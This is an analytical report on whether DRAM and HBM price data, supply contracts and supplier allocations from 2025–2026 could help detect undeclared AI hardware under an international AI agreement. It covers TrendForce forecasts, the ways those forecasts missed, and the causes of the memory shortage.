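# Memory market prices and supplier allocation data as signals of hidden AI buildout

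## What data does the memory market produce, and what would count as a hidden AI buildout?

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the main memory that computers use to hold data while processing it. Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) need a great deal of DRAM, and from late 2025 its price rose at record rates as their owners bought more. Purchases on that scale leave traces in prices, supply contracts and trade statistics. If governments agreed to limit AI development and declare the hardware they own, an outsider might use those traces to detect undeclared hardware. How well that could work depends on how the memory market's figures are produced and what the agreement would require its parties to declare.

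### One supply of wafers

DRAM makers build memory cells on silicon wafers, one cell per bit, and sell the memory by the bit. Conventional DRAM includes DDR, now in its fifth generation (DDR5), used in servers and PCs; LPDDR, used mostly in phones; and GDDR, used in graphics cards. These types don't separate AI from other uses, since Micron also sells low-power LPDDR modules for data center servers.

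The other kind is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM and sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, writes that HBM's connection to the processor is sixteen times as wide as a DDR channel, so the accelerator can reach large amounts of data quickly. Naji adds that makers shifted towards HBM because each wafer of it brought in more revenue and profit.

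HBM and conventional DRAM draw on the same factories. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (October 2025) described HBM3E, the HBM generation then in wide use, and DDR5 as competing for the same production capacity. To make more of one, a manufacturer has to make less of the other until it builds new cleanrooms, which takes years.

A wafer yields fewer bits as HBM than as DDR5, because part of the silicon in a stack goes to the vertical wiring between layers and one faulty layer can spoil the rest. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra gave the wafer trade ratio as 3 to 1, meaning that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer as a bit of DDR5. He expected the ratio to rise with later generations. According to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026), another Micron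 executive told investors in August 2026 that it would approach 4 to 1 with HBM4E, which is due to ramp up in 2027. S&P Global (2026) reports "more than three times", also from a Micron executive. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (Ke, 2026) uses the same factor but takes it from other work. Most of this evidence comes from one seller of HBM, so "about three" is best read as an industry rule of thumb.

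One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI accelerator, carries 80 gigabytes of HBM. The wafer area used to make that memory could have yielded about 240 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for fifteen PCs with 16 gigabytes each. If a maker running 100 wafers of DDR5 moves ten of them to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by 10%. The ten wafers yield only as many bits as 3.3 wafers of DDR5 would, so its total output in bits falls by almost 7%. Someone tracking shipments only in bits would think the maker was shrinking, even though its factories were as busy as before.

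### How buyers and makers settle a price

The spot price is the price for immediate delivery. Most spot traders are brokers, distributors and module makers, firms such as Kingston that mount chips on memory sticks. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ*, from the price service of the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, gives the spot market's share as about 5 to 10% of makers' output. Some product lists on that page date from 2022 and 2023, so the share may have changed. Spot prices normally exceed contract prices in a shortage and fall below them when sellers are clearing surplus stock.

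Spot and contract prices can also move in opposite directions. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) recorded that in July 2019 spot prices rose by 24% on average while the contract price of a common 8-gigabyte DDR4 module fell by 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50. Makers held large stocks that the spot market was too small to absorb. The jump in spot prices did not reflect a surge in real buying.

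The contract price is what large buyers negotiate with memory makers, usually each quarter. Talks often run well into the quarter they cover. Makers and PC companies settled their contracts for July to September 2024 only between late July and August, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Sep. 2024* (2024). Some buyers faced a longer delay in early 2026. Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reported that talks with Chinese phone brands over first-quarter prices would gather pace only towards the end of February. So a quarterly price may not exist until a third or even two-thirds of the quarter has passed.

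Long-term agreements (LTAs) run for a year or more. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Micron had signed sixteen of them, with customers ranging from four very large cloud companies to small automotive suppliers. These run from 2026 to 2030 on take-or-pay terms, so the customer pays for the agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expected the shortage to worsen in 2027 as makers signed more such agreements. LTAs make prices harder to interpret because the buyer's demand may affect the market at signing, while the memory can arrive years later at a price that no longer reflects current conditions.

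HBM is the memory most specific to AI, but its price is one of the weakest signals of a buildout because contracts can fix it for a year at a time. By December 2025, Micron had agreed price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Once the year's price is fixed, a rush of orders for AI accelerators shows up mainly in the price of the conventional DRAM that HBM displaces. In October 2025, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to fall year over year in 2026 while DDR5 prices rose.

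When orders exceed output, memory makers ration supply by assigning each customer a quantity, called an allocation. In a shortage, allocations matter as much as prices. Mehrotra told investors that Micron could not meet demand in any market segment. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) reports that large American cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft were taking a growing share of new supply, helped by their purchase histories and strong demand forecasts. Meanwhile, makers cut deliveries to PC companies, some of which had to buy through module makers at higher prices. A new customer with no purchase history would presumably be among the last to receive memory, or would have to get it through a customer that already had an allocation.

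### Who publishes the figures

Makers and buyers keep their prices confidential, so the public figures come from price reporters, firms that survey both sides and publish a summary. TrendForce and its DRAMeXchange service are the usual source for DRAM. DRAMeXchange bases spot prices for common chips mainly on actual transactions, and may also use bids and offers for rarely traded chips. It sets contract prices by surveying makers, distributors and equipment companies, directly or through intermediaries, and combining their answers with its own view of the market. The main contract series is based on what PC companies paid and what makers sold. DRAMeXchange publishes only a high, a low and an average.

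TrendForce publishes summary data for free and charges for more detail. DRAMeXchange's spot prices are free and updated three times a day, though paying members see them ten to twenty minutes earlier. DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* lists monthly contract prices for PC memory, monthly prices for server modules in a separate package, and quarterly prices for phone memory. TrendForce's press releases include forecasts and market shares. It also sells reports such as the thirteen-page *DRAM Industry Analysis-4Q25*, of which non-subscribers can see only a summary and the table of contents.

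Two gaps in DRAMeXchange's price data seriously limit its use in searching for hidden AI hardware. The contract prices exclude special deals between makers and a small group of strategic customers, and the largest buyers of AI servers are the customers most likely to have such deals. The price list also omits HBM. Even DRAMeXchange's DXI index, meant to track the value of DRAM output, contained only DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 chips in September 2023. TrendForce's forecasts do cover HBM, but mostly as part of a blended figure.

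TrendForce and other research firms sometimes publish different price forecasts. In November 2026, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter and 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027. Counterpoint expected smaller rises, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

### Forecast, estimate and realised price

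News reports often quote a TrendForce percentage without saying whether it is a forecast, a survey estimate or a realised price. A forecast is the price change the firm expects makers and buyers to agree on. A survey estimate is its judgement, after talks end, of what they agreed. A realised price is the average a maker received per bit across everything it shipped, and it appears in company results. The last quarter of 2025 shows how much the three can differ. The late-November forecast comes from TrendForce (2025), and the survey estimate and makers' averages come from TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026).

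| Figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 | Kind | Rise over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM, before 29 October | Forecast | 8–13% |
| Conventional DRAM, 29 October | Forecast | 18–23% |
| Conventional DRAM, 26 November | Forecast | 45–50% |
| Conventional DRAM, 26 February 2026 | Survey estimate | 45–50% |
| Samsung, all DRAM | Realised average | about 40% |
| SK hynix, all DRAM | Realised average | mid-20s |
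| Micron, all DRAM | Realised average | about 17% |

The forecast more than tripled during the quarter it covered. TrendForce then raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from a rise of 55 to 60% on 5 January to one of 90 to 95% four weeks later. TrendForce is the leading specialist and has access to both sides of the negotiation. Gaps this large between forecast and outcome occur even when every large buyer is known, so they are weak evidence of an unknown buyer.

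Realised prices fall short of the survey estimate, and TrendForce partly explains why. SK hynix sells more HBM than its rivals, and HBM prices swing less. Micron negotiated before the steepest rises. TrendForce reports that industry revenue grew by 29.4% in the quarter while the shipments of the three large makers barely changed, so the average price per bit must have risen by under 30%. That is little more than half of the 50 to 55% rise that the same release gives for contract prices of conventional DRAM and HBM together. Micron's accounts show a rise of about 20%, but for a fiscal quarter that closed before the calendar quarter did. Anyone inferring quantities from prices has to choose among these series, and the choice alone can change the answer by a factor of two.

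### What an agreement would have its parties declare

A hidden buildout occurs when an owner acquires AI hardware and does not declare it, though an agreement requires them to. What counts as hidden therefore depends on the obligations in a particular agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one such list of obligations. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that regards advanced AI as a danger to human survival. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, but the draft is specific enough to serve as a model.

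Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Parties would have to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities. They would also have to file a register of the chips' type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold is low. A cluster also counts if its accelerators hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, whatever their speed.

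Two kinds of case are at the edge of the definition. A party may keep smaller sets of chips outside declared sites as long as it does not network them together, so a series of small purchases becomes a violation only when someone connects the chips, and no market record would show that step. A party could also buy chips openly years before the agreement and then leave them off the register. Those chips would also be part of a hidden buildout, but their purchase would look ordinary in the data.

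Verification proposals usually track chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find, especially as developers become more able to link many small sites in place of a large one. AI chips also come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could monitor. But chip tracking depends on complete records, and a party can escape them by diverting chips early or making its own.

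Memory purchases provide a second trace of an AI buildout because memory makers keep their own sales records. A party that falsified its count of accelerators would still have needed memory for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using the public statements and private documents of data center suppliers to find hidden sites, since a data center needs many specialised components besides AI chips. HBM and server DRAM are good examples of these components. No published proposal appears to go further and use memory prices as a signal.

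### Total demand and the unknown buyer

An analyst could use memory market data to check whether the world is buying more memory in total than declared AI hardware and all ordinary uses can explain. Prices are only weak evidence of this, because a product's price can rise without extra demand for it. In early 2026, for example, TrendForce expected graphics memory prices to rise even though demand had softened, because graphics memory shares production processes with DDR5, which was scarce.

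Even a perfect price series could not identify the unknown buyer, because highs, lows and averages contain no names. Buyers' names are in the memory makers' order books, allocations and contracts, which the makers do not publish. For HBM, the buyer listed there may not be the eventual owner. All three makers supply HBM4 to Nvidia, which builds it into accelerators and sells those on. A memory maker's records would therefore lead to Nvidia or another chip designer, and finding the eventual owner would require the chip designer's records. Server DRAM records would lead closer to the data center, since cloud providers and server manufacturers negotiate for that memory directly.

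## What happened to memory prices in 2025 and 2026?

In the summer of 2025, the DRAM market looked like it was in an ordinary recovery. DRAM makers' revenue rose 17.1% from the first quarter to $31.6 billion in the second, according to I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%*, and contract prices for most products had just started to rise again. In its *DRAM Market Bulletin* of 10 September 2025, TrendForce still expected prices to fall in the first half of 2026, though less steeply than it had previously forecast. Instead, the price of conventional DRAM more than tripled in the first half of 2026 and kept rising into the autumn.

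The table below lists TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM contract prices, the later estimates of what happened, and the industry's revenue, which includes HBM. The later estimates for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from press reports that TrendForce relayed, and the other two come from its own surveys.

| Quarter | First forecast | Last forecast | Later estimate | Industry revenue | Revenue growth |
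|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | – | – | – | $41.4bn | 30.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 8–13% | 45–50% | 45–50% | $53.6bn | 29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% | $97bn | 81% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | 58–63% | about 80% | $154.7bn | 59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 13–18% | about 40% | over $192.6bn | 24.5% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 10–15% | – | – | – |

### The rise, quarter by quarter

TrendForce first forecast on 24 September 2025 (the date given in GMT8 Press' *Institution*, 2025) that memory prices would rise 8 to 13% in the fourth quarter. It had raised that forecast twice by 26 November. By then, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), makers had almost run out of stock, and cloud providers were willing to pay more, which was pushing other buyers to raise their offers.

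Memory prices rose most steeply in the first quarter of 2026. On 2 February, TrendForce raised its forecast for the quarter in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) and warned that it might raise it again. DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), published on 1 June, put the rise in contract prices at about 93 to 98%, slightly above that forecast. Industry revenue grew less, by 81%, partly because lower HBM contract prices for 2026 held down SK hynix's average price.

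TrendForce forecast that prices would rise a further 58 to 63% in the second quarter, and it repeated the figure on 1 June, two months into the quarter. DRAM industry revenue rose 59.5% that quarter on only modest growth in shipments, according to Hartware's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, which reprints part of TrendForce's release. Higher prices therefore accounted for most of the extra revenue.

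TrendForce expected price increases to slow sharply in the third quarter of 2026. On 3 July, in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), it forecast increases of 13 to 18%, because PC and phone companies were near the limit of what they could pay and prices were already very high. Four days later, Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that makers were signalling increases of around 30%, and more for server modules. DRAM revenue rose by 24.5%. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that North American cloud providers placed extra orders for RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, after negotiating their multi-year agreements. TrendForce regarded these orders as the main reason contract prices rose.

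At the start of October 2026, TrendForce forecast that memory prices would rise 10 to 15% in the last quarter of the year, and it had not changed that forecast by 1 December. It attributed the slower rise to price ceilings in long-term agreements, which by then covered nearly half of purchases, and to the strained budgets of PC and phone makers.

### Why the published figures disagree

The figures of about 80% for the second quarter and 40% for the third come from a 21 October article by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. In the same article, TrendForce cited several press reports to put the fourth-quarter rise at about 20%, although its own survey team was forecasting 10 to 15%. The article refers only to DRAM contract prices, without specifying whether they include HBM. Published accounts of TrendForce's revenue surveys for the second and third quarters credit rising contract prices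 but give no percentages. The 80% and 40% figures are therefore weaker evidence than the survey estimates for the two preceding quarters.

The revenue figures don't show whether the forecast or the later figure is closer to the actual price rise. If HBM brought in a tenth of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and earned the same amount in the second, revenue from everything else would have had to grow by about 66% to lift the total by 59.5%. Modest growth in shipments would account for a little of that. The implied price rise lies between the forecast and the later figure, and a different assumption about HBM would move it towards either.

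Chip prices slightly favour the higher press figures over TrendForce's forecasts. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing Fortune, reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Compounding the midpoint of each estimate from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 gives a 7.3-fold rise using the press figures and a 5.3-fold rise using TrendForce's forecasts. Prices had probably already begun to climb by October, so the chip's full rise since the third quarter of 2025 was probably more than 5.5-fold, which is hard to reconcile with the lower estimate. But this is a single product, and prices of other types of memory may have risen less.

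Industry revenue grew 4.7-fold over the same year. Shipments changed little, so the average price per bit can't have risen by much more than that. The average includes HBM, whose price makers usually fix for a year, and memory that large customers bought on older or capped terms. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* attributed SK hynix's slow price growth to long-term contracts. A quarter later, SK hynix's prices grew the fastest among the three large makers, and its revenue rose 43.4% while Micron's rose 10.4%. Part of that jump probably came from catching up with price increases its rivals had already received, so a maker's revenue can reflect market conditions from months earlier.

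Some press reports also mix two of TrendForce's series, one for conventional DRAM and one that blends in HBM. The series with the larger increase has changed over time. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the blended price rose about five percentage points more than the conventional DRAM price. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce forecast a blended rise of 80 to 85%, ten points lower than its forecast for conventional DRAM. For the fourth quarter of 2026, the blended forecast was 15 to 20%, again higher than the conventional one.

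The average price of memory can rise faster than the price of any single type when a more expensive type gains share. HBM3E cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce. In a hypothetical market where HBM makes up 5% of bits and costs four times as much as DDR5, the average bit costs 1.15 times as much as a DDR5 bit. If DDR5's price then rises 10%, HBM's price stays the same and HBM's share grows to 7%, the average rises 13%, to about 1.30 times the original DDR5 price. The gap between the average's rise and DDR5's rise is not enough to identify a surge in HBM shipments, because changes in HBM's own price also affect it, as they did in early 2026.

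Counterpoint, a rival research firm, put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, against TrendForce's $192.6 billion. That difference of under 4% is much smaller than the disagreements over price. Counterpoint also estimated that shipments grew by only about 4% in the quarter and that the average gigabit sold for $1.90. The 16-gigabit DDR5 chip sold for $48, or $3 per gigabit, about 58% more than that average. The most quoted contract prices were therefore well above what the average buyer paid.

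### How far the forecasts missed

To be detectable, a hidden purchase would have to affect prices enough to stand out from these forecast errors. The table compares the midpoint of TrendForce's first forecast for each quarter with the midpoint of the later estimate. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much higher the price ended than the forecast implied. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, a price of 100 was forecast to rise to 110.5 but rose to 147.5, which is 33% higher.

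| Quarter | First forecast, midpoint | Later estimate, midpoint | Miss in percentage points | Price above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 10.5% | 47.5% | 37 | 33% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.5% | 95.5% | 38 | 24% |
| Q2 2026 | 60.5% | 80% | 19.5 | 12% |
| Q3 2026 | 15.5% | 40% | 24.5 | 21% |

On average, prices ended about 23% above the first forecast. If the press reports for the two later quarters are wrong and TrendForce's forecasts were right, the average miss falls to about 14%. Even 14% is more than the rise TrendForce now expects for the fourth quarter of 2026.

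None of the four forecasts was too high. They ran about 23% low, and an analyst who had known this in advance could have corrected for it, leaving a typical error of about 9%. But nobody knew it in September 2025, when the same firm still expected prices to fall the following year. For someone monitoring the market at the time, 23% is the better measure of noise, and 9% is close to a best case. Both figures come from four quarters of a single shortage, and forecasts would probably be more accurate in a calm market.

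Waiting for a later forecast can improve accuracy, but not reliably. A month into the fourth quarter of 2025, TrendForce's revised forecast of 18 to 23% still implied a price 22% too low. A month into the first quarter of 2026, its forecast was within 2% of the final estimate. In the second and third quarters of 2026, the firm did not revise its forecasts until late in the quarter, and the press figures still ended up well above them. An observer who relies on late forecasts also loses most of the early warning that a price signal should provide.

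### Which buyers paid more

Cloud providers led the buying, but memory prices rose at least as fast for PC and phone makers. In February 2026 TrendForce forecast that first-quarter prices would rise by around 90% for server DRAM and phone memory, and more than double for PC memory. A month earlier it had described notebook shipments as weak, but memory makers had shifted capacity to servers, and PC companies were competing for what remained.

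Revenue at the smaller Taiwanese makers shows the same pattern. Nanya, which sells mostly older kinds of DRAM, grew its revenue 6.7-fold, from $627 million in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly $4.2 billion a year later, and Winbond grew as fast. Over the same period, DRAM revenue grew 5.4-fold at Samsung, fourfold at SK hynix and 3.7-fold at Micron, although these three make the HBM used in AI accelerators. Sales growth was therefore a misleading guide to the source of new demand, because it was fastest at the makers least involved in AI.

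DDR4 memory became more expensive per gigabit than its successor, DDR5. The benchmark 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs rose 5.8% in a month to a record $27.50 in October 2026, according to DRAMeXchange data cited by TechRadar. Its September price was therefore about $3.25 per gigabit, compared with $3 for DDR5. The large makers were phasing out older products faster than their customers could switch. The memory in some cheap consumer devices cost more than the devices sold for, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*.

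TrendForce reported in *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* that phone brands had accepted DRAM makers' quotes almost unconditionally in the first half of 2026 but had since begun to resist. It expected the quarterly price rise to narrow to about 8 to 13%. Demand was also weakening by then, with phone and PC shipments down about 20%, according to TechRadar.

Graphics memory prices are the most confusing for anyone looking for AI hardware, because they rose both when AI contributed little to demand and when it contributed a lot. In July 2026 TrendForce reported that a new Nvidia workstation card had created less demand than expected for GDDR7, the latest type, and that weak notebook sales had also reduced demand. Prices rose anyway, as they had at the start of the year. By the fourth quarter AI chips had become the main source of GDDR7 demand, according to *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*,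 the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's account of TrendForce's forecast.

Cloud providers had to spend far more for the same hardware. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage would take 47% of the large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high. TrendForce expected total capital spending to grow by 50% that year, so spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would have to fall by about 9%. Even with the 2026 estimate, a company's reported spending is a poor guide to how much hardware it bought, because much of an increase may come from higher memory prices.

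From the first half of 2026, cloud providers and server companies moved some systems from 96- and 128-gigabyte modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones, according to DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). American cloud providers stockpiled DRAM in the second quarter because they lacked the processors to finish their servers. Holding on to it made sense because TrendForce expected the supply of server modules to grow by only 15 to 20% in 2027. A large stock of memory with no matching servers can therefore reflect ordinary caution.

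### How makers rationed memory

Even at higher prices, demand for memory exceeded supply, so makers also chose whom to supply. In February 2026 TrendForce reported that makers were dividing server memory based on their own estimates of each customer's actual demand, while trying to keep a balance among their most important customers. This gave makers a reason to question orders that looked too large for a customer's business, so a company buying for a hidden cluster would have needed a plausible explanation, at least during a shortage.

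PC companies had less bargaining power, and memory makers cut shipments to them again in the second quarter. In the third quarter, memory makers were still delivering the volumes they had promised PC companies for 2026, but were moving more capacity to servers. Phone makers' allocations were still tight in the fourth quarter even though phone production was shrinking.

Long-term agreements then removed much of the supply from the open market. By August 2026 Samsung planned to commit 60 to 70% of its DRAM and flash capacity to them, according to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026). TrendForce expected price rises from the third quarter onwards to come mainly from customers without agreements and from extra volumes that customers with agreements bought outside them. A new customer would probably buy on the open market, where its orders would affect prices more than the same volume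 under an old contract.

The spot market gave little early warning of this. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of 22 July described spot trading as subdued, with sellers holding back and buyers unwilling to chase prices. Contract prices were rising at the time.

### The slowdown at the end of 2026

By November the outlook had become less certain. On 6 November, according to TechRadar, TrendForce expected price increases to accelerate in the first quarter of 2027. EconoTimes reported that at a presentation in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast slower price growth of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two. Compounded, the midpoints imply a rise of about 19% over 2027, less than the average forecast miss in a single quarter of the past year.

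At the end of November, TrendForce described a base case in which contract prices start falling in the first quarter of 2028, and a worse case in which they start falling at the end of 2027. It cited limits on data center construction, possible cuts in Nvidia's financing for smaller cloud companies, and new American export controls on advanced AI chips. Memory makers disagree. According to *Trendforce*, an article on the site of the Swiss electronics retailer Digitec, Micron's chief executive said in September that supply would be considerably tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 fiscal years than in 2026, and SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Both companies negotiate better prices when buyers fear a shortage, but they also see orders that TrendForce does not.

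According to the same forecast, Chinese cloud providers cut their orders for server DRAM from early in the fourth quarter, and North American ones took most of the memory this freed. TrendForce kept its price forecast of 10 to 15% for the quarter. Even a large shift in who is buying may barely affect the price when other customers are waiting for supply.

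## How much of the price rise can be traced to AI?

Data centers accounted for almost all the growth in memory demand in 2026, since phone and PC shipments were shrinking, and AI is the main reason data centers bought so much. But memory makers entered the surge with little spare capacity, and customers who feared a shortage ordered early and ordered extra. Some of these pressures would have raised prices without any new AI hardware, and nobody has more than a rough idea of how large they are.

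### Wafers that went into HBM

In June 2026 TrendForce estimated HBM's share of the large makers' DRAM wafers at 18% at the end of 2025, 22% at the end of 2026 and about 30% at the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲*. It put HBM's share of the bits at only 8%, 9% and about 13% on the same dates. These figures imply that a wafer yields 2.5 to 2.9 times as many bits of conventional DRAM as of HBM, close to the usual rule of thumb of three.

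If makers had put every HBM wafer of late 2026 into conventional DRAM, they would have made about 28% more of it. That difference built up over several years. If HBM's share of wafers had stayed at its end-of-2025 level, conventional DRAM would have had only about 5% more wafers a year later. A 5% loss looks modest next to a price that more than tripled, so HBM is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless buyers were willing to pay almost any price for the missing bits.

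### Server memory for inference and agents

The start of the surge fits demand for ordinary server memory better than demand for HBM. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), which reprints a TrendForce release, dates the upturn to the third quarter of 2025. Companies were then installing AI servers faster than expected, and large cloud providers began stockpiling DDR5 and planning their purchases for 2026 and 2027. Two quarters earlier, conventional DRAM prices had been falling, even though HBM was already using a substantial share of the wafers.

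TrendForce attributes the American cloud providers' buying to inference, the running of trained models for users. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposted TrendForce's forecast for the first quarter of 2026, adds that these companies had been bringing orders forward since late 2025.

TrendForce expected server shipments to grow 17% in 2026 and faster in 2027. *2027年記憶體市況分化 DRAM吃緊、NAND Flash恐反轉向下* (魏) lists TrendForce's reasons as higher spending by North American cloud providers, new processors from Intel and AMD, and the commercial spread of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The new processors would have led some companies to replace their servers whatever happened in AI.

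It is hard to say how much of the server demand was for AI, because the same memory module can hold an online shop's database or an AI agent's working data. Clubic's *OpenAI a signé des deals pour 40% de la RAM mondiale* reports that TrendForce estimated data centers would take 70% of all memory chips made in 2026, but that covers every kind of data center. TrendForce also expected the large cloud providers' capital spending to rise 98% in 2026, but that doesn't show AI's share either, because higher memory prices inflate the figure.

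### Why supply could not catch up

After the market slumped in 2022 and 2023, the three large makers cut production to stop prices falling. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, traces their caution to earlier booms and busts. Booms in the 1990s led to overbuilding, price falls of more than 60% and bankruptcies, and the number of significant DRAM makers has since dropped from about twenty to three or four. After the pandemic shortage, the remaining makers were more careful about adding capacity.

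Technical progress has slowed too. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density only doubled over the past decade, after rising about a hundredfold per decade in the industry's fastest years. New processes can still bring large gains, such as Samsung's latest, which yields about 70% more bits per wafer than the process two generations before it. But converting a production line takes time and lowers output at first, so it is a poor way to relieve a sudden shortage.

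New factories take even longer. According to 魏, most of those planned for 2027 will start large-scale production in the second half of that year and add substantially to output only in 2028. It is unclear how far makers have deliberately limited supply, because shipments are the same whether a maker delays a factory to keep prices high or is waiting for a cleanroom. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reports that Micron made a deal with the Taiwanese manufacturer Powerchip to get more DRAM capacity, which a company trying to limit supply would have had little reason to do.

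Trade policy removed some capacity at the cheaper end of the market. When large makers upgrade, they normally sell their old equipment to low-cost manufacturers. Burch (2026) writes in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, a study for the investment firm Contrary, that Korean makers put working machines into storage in 2025 because they feared American retaliation if the equipment reached Chinese companies.

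The end of DDR4 production accounts for little of the rise. Nanya, which sells mostly older types of memory, added about $3.6 billion to its quarterly revenue between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, or 2.4% of the industry's increase. The large makers sold DDR4 as well, so DDR4's full share was higher. DDR4 production lines take up space that newer products could use, and AI probably hastened their closure.

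### Orders placed out of fear

Rationing gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. A PC company that needs 100,000 modules and expects to receive half of what it requests can ask for 200,000, or ask two makers for 100,000 each. The makers then see orders for twice the company's real demand.

According to Patel and colleagues, companies placed years' worth of orders during the pandemic, often two or three times over, and memory makers could not tell real demand from panic buying. Buyers emptied the makers' warehouses, and prices peaked in 2021.

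Burch reports that DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. TrendForce's figure for the makers' own stocks was 3.3 weeks, the lowest in seven years and about a third of the usual level, according to Wccftech's *AI Sparks a DRAM Supercycle After Years of Stagnation*. At a steady rate of sales, a fall of six and a half weeks means that buyers took about an eighth of a year's supply on top of what the factories were producing. Some of that memory went into machines and some into the buyers' own warehouses, but the makers' stock figures don't show how much went to each.

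Customers with no connection to AI also worried about supply. TrendForce's forecast for early 2026, as reposted by MEXC, described makers of consumer products paying more for priority in case the shortage got worse.

Some customers were probably still requesting more memory than they needed in late 2026. SK hynix's head of HBM sales told analysts that customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. TrendForce had estimated the gap between DRAM supply and demand in 2026 at 1 to 2%. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers one company's HBM and the second covers the whole DRAM market, and a seller gains from describing demand as enormous.

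### Causes that add up to more than 100%

TrendForce's gap between supply and demand is only 1 to 2%, which makes it difficult to divide the price rise among its causes. HBM's larger share took about 5% of conventional DRAM's wafers, stocks fell by an eighth of a year's supply, and server shipments grew 17%. If any one of these changes had not happened, supply might have covered demand. An analyst could therefore use the same counterfactual argument to blame the whole shortage on HBM, on servers or on stockpiling.

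The gap between memory supply and demand was wider before prices rose, because expensive memory has since discouraged people from buying phones and PCs. That weakens the argument for small causes such as DDR4, but the argument still holds for the larger ones. Any percentage given for AI's share of the price rise therefore depends on which causes the analyst removes first.

Memory prices can rise steeply without AI. Patel and colleagues describe earlier surges in the 1990s, 2010, 2017–2018 and the pandemic, which came from Windows PCs, smartphones, cloud servers and home working. The 2025–2026 surge was larger, and AI is the best explanation for the difference, but a shortage alone is weak evidence of AI buying.

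### How DDR5 came to earn more than HBM

Memory makers allocate wafers partly by how much revenue each kind of memory brings in. In mid-2025, a bit of HBM3E sold for four to five times as much as a bit of server DDR5, according to I-Connect007. Since HBM needs about three times the wafer area per bit, a wafer of HBM3E brought in 1.3 to 1.7 times as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5. DDR5 prices then climbed, while HBM prices, set by yearly contracts, barely changed.

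The table shows the effect, assuming that HBM prices did not change, that server DDR5 prices rose as fast as conventional DRAM prices generally, and that the trade ratio was exactly three.

| Period | HBM price per bit, relative to DDR5 | Revenue per HBM wafer, relative to DDR5 |
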